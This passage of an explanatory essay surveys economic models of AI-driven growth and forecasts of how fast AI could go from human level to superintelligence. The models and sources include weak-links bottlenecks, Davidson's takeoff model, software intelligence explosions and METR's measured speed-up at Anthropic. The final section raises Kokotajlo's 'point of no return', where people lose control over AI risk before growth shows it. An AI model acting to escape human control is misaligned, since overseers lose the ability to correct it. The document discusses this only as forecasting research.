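| Unlimited | 2.00 |

Unlimited productivity on half of all tasks therefore only doubles output. But machines now do the first group of tasks, so the people who used to do them are free to do other work. If they move to the second group and double its output, *z* rises to 2 and total output to 4.

This limits how far output can rise, but not how fast. A fourfold rise takes ten years at 15% growth a year, or thirty years at 4.7%. Once output reaches the limit, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, unless machines learn to do those too.

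The limit depends on the share of tasks that AI automates and on the elasticity. The next table assumes that productivity on the automated tasks is unlimited, and that people did all the tasks at the start and are equally good at each.

| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
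| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

If AI could do 95% of tasks, output could rise a great deal before the other 5% stopped it from rising further. But a lawyer may take years to retrain as an electrician, and the remaining tasks may need land or equipment as well as workers, so the columns that assume workers move to those tasks show a best case.

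The elasticity is uncertain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, a value that goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and notes that published estimates range from below one to above one. If the elasticity is one or higher, no task is essential, and unlimited productivity on even one task could make output unlimited. The published estimates also come from ordinary economies, in which nobody has seen half of all tasks become almost free.

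### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3, the value they use.

They also consider unlimited productivity in all the cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP. Output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level at 0.75. These calculations hold the rest of the economy fixed, so the small increases describe the immediate effect of better AI, before workers and investment have had time to adjust. If the freed workers doubled the workforce in the remaining jobs, output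 would rise by nearly half at an elasticity of 0.3. If the economy also doubled its capital to equip them, output would reach about 2.4 times its original level.

Jones and Tonetti studied several decades of automation in American industries. A firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch saves little at first. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's.

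They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the American private business sector would have lost 87% of its total factor productivity growth up to 2023, even though machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did. This is because, as with software, better machines soon bring little benefit if they can't take over more tasks.

The measurements behind this history are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the important tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did in different years, a method they call "heroic". When they halved its estimates of how fast automation had spread, machines' advantage over people in the private business sector fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their account of how much automation contributed to past growth therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimates, though the logic of weak links doesn't.

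They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas allow more automation. In one version, machines keep improving as they have across private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference over the next 75 years.

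In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gave updated figures of 7.3% for 2030 and 13% for 2040, and concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly".

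The two futures differ so much because of the strength of feedback in the model, *Φ*, for which the threshold is again 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate *Φ* at 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. When *Φ* is below 1, growth eventually settles at the rate of population growth multiplied by *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*). If population grows by 1% a year, a *Φ* of 0.95 gives 19% growth and a *Φ* of 0.90 gives 9%. A small error in the estimate would therefore greatly change the long-run forecast but hardly affect the forecast for the next few decades, because the economy approaches its long-run growth rate slowly.

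The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the historical rate, so its dates are better read as an illustration than a forecast. It still shows that double-digit growth could arrive within fifteen years even if weak links delay it.

### Replies to the weak-links argument

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this argument. Researchers see AI improving quickly at many tasks, while economists look at the tasks where it hasn't improved. In a paper with the same title as his talk, Jones writes that growth would accelerate only after automation had removed the vast majority of weak links.

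Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports much faster growth in GATE, Epoch's model of AI and the economy. With the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50–70% of tasks. Epoch's researchers were surprised that growth accelerated so early.

In the simple formula for bottlenecks, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited productivity on 30% of tasks roughly doubles output once workers move to the remaining 70%. Growth averages about 20% a year if the doubling takes four years, but under 4% if it takes twenty. Partial automation can therefore cause a temporary surge in growth, provided firms adopt AI and workers change jobs quickly. Lasting growth at that pace would require machines to keep taking over more tasks.

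In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to the talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than in even Jones's fastest scenario, and objects to the assumption that the economy always needs the same set of tasks, because people might develop new products that avoid the scarce ones.

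Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways to do old tasks. In their model, a farmer can till the soil by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor, but somebody or something still has to till it. They also tried a version in which new goods require new tasks, and many of the predictions were similar. The objection would be stronger if consumers stopped wanting whatever only people could provide. There is no clear reason to expect this for the care of an elderly relative or a live sports match, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades.

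### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Even if theory permits explosive growth, it may not happen soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving dramatically, but they consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely within the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Moll has also bet that American output per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033.

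They recommend first estimating how rich a country will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7% a year. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it must average 6.1% over the next ten to reach the same level. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the economy ten times as large after fifteen years and a hundred times as large after thirty.

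This arithmetic shows how much a long run of double-digit growth would involve, but it is a weaker argument against a prediction that growth will exceed 10% for a year or two. People's guesses about future wealth may also be no more reliable than their guesses about growth, since both may rest on what they have seen in their own lifetimes.

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth:

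1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

The speed of automation is probably the most important of these for a forecast of only 10–15 years. Jones points out that driverless cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, an American defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005. Software that does office work could spread faster, because firms don't need new vehicles or roads to use it. But they would still have to reorganize their work around it.

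Automation may not have to reach the whole economy, though. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, AI did half of all tasks, and output quadrupled once workers had moved to the remaining tasks. If this took ten years, growth would be in double digits throughout. If it took thirty, growth would be 4.7%, within the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. So the same technology could fit either forecast, depending on how quickly people adopt it.

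The assumption about spending comes from Baumol's effect. As AI makes some things cheap, people may spend more on "messy" jobs that are hard to automate, on services they want from another person, or on things that need scarce physical inputs. This limits growth even if AI becomes extremely good at everything else. Workers who leave automated jobs can soften the effect by producing more of those services, but they can't add to scarce inputs such as land in central London.

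Imas discusses the problem of finding buyers further in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* One version of it comes from the writer Martin Ford, who argued that workers are also customers, so an economy that automates most jobs loses the people who buy its products. The workers' income goes to the owners of the machines instead, and if the owners invested it, growth could even increase. In the model where capital does all the work, raising the share of output that people invest from 25% to 50% raises growth from 3.3% to 11.7%. But the model assumes that somebody will buy what the machines make, and firms will build more machines only if they expect that to happen.

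Cyber incidents would have to be large and frequent to keep growth low for long. In the same model with machines twice as productive, one attack that destroyed 5% of capital would lower output once and leave the growth rate at 11.7%. If attacks destroyed an extra 5% of capital every year, growth would fall to 6.7%. Weak links could make the damage worse. Jones warns that breaking a single essential link, such as the financial system, can be very costly, so the harm from AI might arrive sooner than the benefits.

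The claim that double-digit growth requires an explosion in technology is harder to defend. In the model where capital does all the work, making machines twice as productive brings double-digit growth even without further inventions. Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth. Explosive progress in research would make double-digit growth much more likely, but sufficiently rapid automation of production could bring it about for a time on its own.

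Moll and Imas have identified real obstacles, but the five assumptions do not all have to hold fully. Their case is strongest on timing, because for growth to pass 10% within fifteen years, firms must adopt AI widely, move or replace workers, and build the necessary equipment, all faster than they have with earlier technologies.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which turns assumptions about AI into estimates for the American economy up to 2030. Users choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios but don't assign them probabilities.

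| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Comparable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Cautious academic and OECD studies |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Forecasts by banks and consultants in 2023 |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Models of growth driven by human-level AI |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher. This happens because builders and electricians become scarcer relative to office workers. The institute also surveyed the American public, whose median answers came close to the substantial scenario.

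Most of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. If growth without AI is about 2%, the extreme scenario's final year of 15% growth accounts for roughly two-fifths of its total gain. It would therefore be hard to tell from the first year or two of economic statistics which scenario was under way.

Research adds little to growth in any of the three scenarios, with new ideas raising labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. AI increases the amount of research, but physical tasks such as running experiments still limit it. As in Jones's 1995 theory, a one-off increase in research effort raises the level of technology but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

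The model cannot produce an explosion, because the user sets the path of AI's abilities in advance. Faster research in the model therefore doesn't lead to better AI that automates more research, the feedback that drives the results of Davidson and colleagues. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably too low.

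Moll and Imas cite the model in support of their view because growth reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario. The model is useful evidence of how much the economy would have to change for growth to reach 15% by 2030. It is much weaker evidence about whether growth could explode in the 2030s, because it omits the feedback that might cause this and ends before then.

Economists who work on these models do not divide neatly into opposing groups. Korinek also co-wrote the paper by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity arrives within six years, and Charles Jones worked on both the Anthropic model and the study of weak links. The models share much of their mathematics and differ mainly in how quickly AI takes over new tasks and whether better AI speeds up its own development.

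## Models of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence

A few models estimate how long a takeoff would last. They combine a guess at how much AI has to improve with a guess at how fast it would improve as it took over more of the research. Both guesses have changed since the best known of these models appeared in 2023, and researchers can now check some of these guesses against what AI does inside the companies that build it.

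### Davidson's model of 2023

The three-year estimate that Scott Alexander compared to the face of Everest comes from Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Davidson defined takeoff as the period in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. This period ends at human-level AI, where Bostrom's definition of takeoff begins. Davidson chose this period because he thought people disagreed more about the approach to human level than about what came after.

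Davidson measured the distance between the two milestones in effective compute. His best guess was that training human-level AI would take 10,000 times as much as training AI that could do 20% of the tasks, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. He then simulated how fast effective compute would grow as companies spent more, chips improved and software became more efficient.

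| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human research and rising investment, in a rough calculation | 8 years |
| The same, with more of the bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI that also speeds up research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with different assumptions | 3 years |

In the first row, effective compute grows about threefold a year, so it takes eight years to grow 10,000-fold. Automation then cuts the more careful estimate from 12 years to 5. The median is lower still, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. If so, AI would already be doing much of the research by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

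Across all the runs, the 10th percentile was 0.8 years, the median 2.9 and the 90th percentile 12.5. Davidson's own range was wider, from 0.3 years to 20, because he also allowed for sudden advances and for delays that the simulation left out.

He expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year. Human-level AI would raise the effort on software research more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. This estimate was his judgment, not a result of the simulation, which concentrated on the earlier period.

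### Under a year without a jump

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson gives about a 15% chance that the takeoff would last less than a year, and about 60% that it would last less than five, even if AI improved without any sudden jumps. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and could grow a hundredfold.

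| Extra effective compute needed | Growing fivefold a year | Growing a hundredfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 100 million times | 11.4 years | 4 years |

A takeoff of a few months therefore requires both a small gap and fast growth. Davidson's argument for a small gap starts with chimpanzees, which might be unable to do 20% of human cognitive tasks even if evolution had prepared them for those tasks. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. A model three times as large would normally train on three times as much data, so it would need roughly ten times the compute.

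He also pointed out that automating part of a job is hard, because its tasks depend on one another and firms often take decades to reorganize around a new machine. If AI improved much faster than firms could reorganize, they might have little use for AI that could do a fifth of a job until shortly before AI could do the whole job.

His main argument for a large gap is that machines are much better at some tasks than at others. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work they did in 1700 without coming close to automating the rest. The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out this unevenness because it puts intelligence on a single scale.

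Current AI is uneven in this way. Cunningham and colleagues report that models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but mostly fail at complex debugging. This is evidence for a larger gap than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests, though it doesn't show how long AI would take to close it.

Davidson was estimating what AI could do, not what firms would use it for. If AI remained under human control, he expected its use to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks over about ten years.

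### What has changed since 2023

Several of Davidson's assumptions now look too slow. He expected effective compute to grow about fivefold a year at first, before AI automation made a difference, and later about 2.5-fold. Genewein and colleagues now estimate tenfold growth a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in four years instead of eight, even without further help from AI.

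Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, based on a guess that training such a system with 2020 methods would take 10^36 calculations. Nobody knows the true figure, but AI's progress in research makes such a high estimate harder to defend. Davidson calculated that lowering the median estimate to 10^31 calculations would raise his probability of a takeoff lasting under a year from 25% to 40%, and of one lasting under three years from 50% to 70%.

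Davidson also guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, it would make AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In 2023 he thought AI could do less than 1% of those tasks. The latest evidence from Anthropic implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Either AI is already near the start of the takeoff he described, or AI research has been easier to automate than the rest of the economy by a wider margin than he expected.

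However, Davidson's model included software and computing power but not training data. If the remaining skills need data that is slow or expensive to collect, extra compute will bring less progress than the model implies.

### An explosion driven by software alone

New chips require factories, but a company can use better software in its research almost immediately. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that software improvements could sustain an intelligence explosion without new hardware, because they could speed up research enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.

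Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Progress would keep accelerating only if the returns to research effort, the ratio *λ*/*β* in Jones's equation, were above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, although the uncertainty is substantial.

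A simplified calculation shows what these numbers mean. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, at first no faster than people did, and researchers never duplicate one another's work (*λ* = 1). If the returns are *q*, the growth rate of software efficiency rises in proportion to *A*^(1 − 1/*q*), where *A* is efficiency relative to its starting level. The time until progress is ten times as fast is then

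0.9 / [(1 − 1/*q*) × *g*] years,

where *g* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grows in a year at the start. Published estimates of that factor for the whole of AI training run from 3.5 to 10, and an older one for initial training alone is 3.

| Returns to research effort | Time to tenfold pace, starting at threefold a year | Starting at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.9 years | 2.3 years |
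| 1.5 | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 1.9 | 1.7 years | 10 months |

Chan and colleagues' own figure of about a year and a half falls inside this range. At ten times the pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

The number of years of progress that could fit into one year also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The next table starts from threefold growth a year and assumes that progress accelerates until software reaches that limit. It shows how many years of progress, at the original pace, would happen in the last year before the limit.

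| Returns to research effort | If software can become 1,000 times as efficient | If it can become a million times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.5 | 4.2 years | 9.9 years |
| 1.9 | 5.2 years | 11.3 years |

An explosion could therefore produce several years of progress in one year even if the limit were fairly low. But if only a thousandfold improvement were possible, the explosion would produce just over six years of progress in total, however strong the feedback. Nobody has measured the limit.

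### Whether computing power would hold it back

AIs doing research would need computing power to test their ideas. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of chips stayed fixed, millions of new AI researchers could spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

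A common model of research effort multiplies labour and compute, each raised to an exponent that reflects its importance. If compute has an exponent of two-thirds, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%. A summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives roughly this exponent and finds that it cuts the returns from extra researchers to about a third of their value. Returns of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6, and progress with fixed hardware would slow even after full automation.

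Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of roughly constant size. If they must test each idea at close to the scale of the largest models, experiments will grow with those models and use up the compute saved. Chan and colleagues say the limited data rule out a software explosion in that case, but it is unclear whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones.

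Many past improvements appear to have worked best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training efficiency has recently improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this is true of AI in general, a new algorithm might bring little benefit until a company had enough chips to use it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to huge training runs because their employers kept buying more chips. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find methods that work better on smaller runs.

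In an experiment at METR, AI agents worked on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task at which human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. This shows that adding more of the same agents can quickly stop helping. It doesn't show that AI research has a permanent limit, because more capable agents may get further.

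The compute bottleneck is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. It is a weaker objection to a takeoff in which the number of chips also grows, and the world's stock of AI chips currently grows about 3.3-fold a year. Local opposition could slow that growth, as it contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

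### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. In their main feedback loop, more research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort.

The strength of the loop is the product of its three steps' elasticities, so one weak step can hold back the whole loop. If the elasticities were 1, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the strength would be 0.4, well below the threshold of 1.

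For the first step, they compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Both grew about threefold a year, which gives an elasticity of 1. For the second, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Each point on the index corresponds to roughly 15% more effective compute.

There was almost no direct evidence on how much research effort an extra point of capability adds, but it is possible to estimate how much it would have to add for progress to accelerate without outside help. A one-point gain takes about 15% more software efficiency, which, at recent returns to research, takes about 15% more research effort. If the more capable AI adds more than 15% to research effort, it adds more than its own development required, and progress can accelerate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from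 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make research at least 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues then looked at how much productivity had risen. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, staff in an Anthropic survey said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

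This suggests that the loop had a little under 60% of the strength it needed, but the result is sensitive to the inputs.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Recent gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff became four times as productive, but account for only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

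The alternative in the second row, from a 2026 estimate that covers all of AI training, would put the loop above the threshold. The productivity figures in the last two rows may be more realistic. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

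The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold productivity gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably rising, so their estimate does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It is stronger evidence that the loop was too weak on average over that period than that it was still too weak when they published in September 2026.

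Even a self-sustaining loop might mainly improve the narrow abilities it depends on. AI could get much better at writing fast code while improving slowly at work such as managing people, where success is hard to check. That would not yet be superintelligence by the field's definitions. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could spread, though, if a narrow system discovered, for instance, how to make AI learn new tasks from very few examples.

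### Measuring the speed-up inside Anthropic

The best current evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on the company's models, computing power and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

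They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

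Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's older scores are too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, so some of the measured increase began before AI was contributing much.

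Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it.

Other figures show how quickly companies are handing work to AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. However, progress may not increase in proportion to the work delegated.

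Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly caused by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has probably already crossed this threshold. METR, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

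Cotra calculates that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. However, a loop below the self-sustaining threshold can also double the pace of progress. In a simple version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop of strength *G* eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *G*) if outside inputs keep growing steadily.

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
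|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.41 | 1.7 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

The third row corresponds to the 9% estimate before rounding. A speed-up of 1.7 times, roughly what METR's figures imply for AI's contribution, could therefore come from a loop less than half as strong as an explosion requires, but it could equally come from the early stage of a much stronger loop. The pace would level off in the weaker loop even as AI kept improving, whereas in the stronger one each new model would bring a larger speed-up than the last.

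### Whether time horizons are accelerating

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which AI succeeds 50% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also publishes a horizon for 80% success, which is much shorter. Both have been popular with forecasters because they seem to offer a direct way to predict the automation of long projects from test results.

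Forecasters disagree about whether the horizons are growing super-exponentially, with each doubling shorter than the last. The difference soon matters. Suppose, for example, that the horizon is now 8 hours and the next doubling takes four months. A year of human work, about 2,000 hours, is then eight doublings away.

| Each doubling takes | Time until AI can do a year-long project |
|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 46 months |
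| As long as the last | 32 months |
| 10% less time than the last | 23 months |

In the last row, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon means that the AI has no maximum task length, which would be true of AI that could do anything a person could. People who expect acceleration argue that doubling the horizon should get easier as tasks get longer, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year one. But long projects may require kinds of judgment that short tests don't measure.

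The data have not settled the question. METR's January 2026 update raised the number of test tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still few for measuring how the trend changes for the longest tasks. Over a few doublings, a 10% change in doubling time is also hard to distinguish from the effect of an unusually good or bad model.

The uncertainty greatly affects forecasts that rely on these horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the assumption about super-exponential growth alone could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative is easier to check because it has eight parameters instead of 33, but it dates from February and does not account for the later evidence from Anthropic.

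The AI Futures Project itself now prefers another measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would. They instead estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate from how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, the next three doublings would make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. This measure avoids arguments about task length but depends on reports from staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

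### The AI Futures Project's model

The project became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

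AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculations behind the scenario. It simulates how AI speeds up research as it passes a series of milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | It would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
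| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The new model's forecast for the automated coder was three to five years later than the old model's, largely because it included a smaller speed-up from AI before full automation. The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

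METR's assessment then contradicted the assumption of a small early speed-up. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with the most aggressive assumptions, their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by then. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

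They tried several methods, which gave these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
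| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The straight-line methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which could make their forecasts too slow, but the simulations include it. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that also matched a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later, because a higher starting point in May implies slower growth since then.

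The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of them start from Anthropic's figures, and the February date comes from simulations that had been very unlikely under the model. If 1.4 were the right measure of the overall acceleration and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, without having worked out why their model had been wrong.

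Most of these are dates for a milestone on the way to superintelligence, not estimates of the last stage's length. For that stage, Lifland and colleagues cite another simple model by Davidson, which reaches superintelligence in about a year if software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. This is close to his 2023 judgment that the step from human-level AI would take less than a year. The model's result also depends on the same unresolved question of whether more AI researchers can keep making progress without a matching increase in computing power.

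## Whether economic growth is a good marker, and what the figures show

Much of the best evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from inside a few companies, and outsiders cannot fully check it. Statistical agencies, however, publish estimates of economic output every quarter, and AI companies cannot withhold them. Output would therefore be a good marker of takeoff if it responded to AI early enough and the statistics captured the response.

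### Definitions based on growth

In 2020, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people used it wherever it was profitable. With growth at about 3% a year, that means 30%, the threshold for explosive growth. The definition doesn't depend on how the AI works, and a tenfold rise has a rough precedent in the Industrial Revolution.

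Cotra's definition concerns what AI could do for the economy if firms adopted it wherever profitable, so AI could meet the definition for years while actual growth stayed near 3%. Other definitions depend on measured output. One dates transformative AI to the first year in which world output doubles, and Christiano's test for a slow takeoff compares the dates of two doublings.

Some people argue that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to world output. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* partly to answer this argument.

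### Losing control before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo thinks the most important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This probably wouldn't happen on a single day, since people could lose influence over the future gradually.

He argues that more capable AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but that the two might require different abilities and follow after different delays. He compares predicting AI from economic output with using the trend in global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

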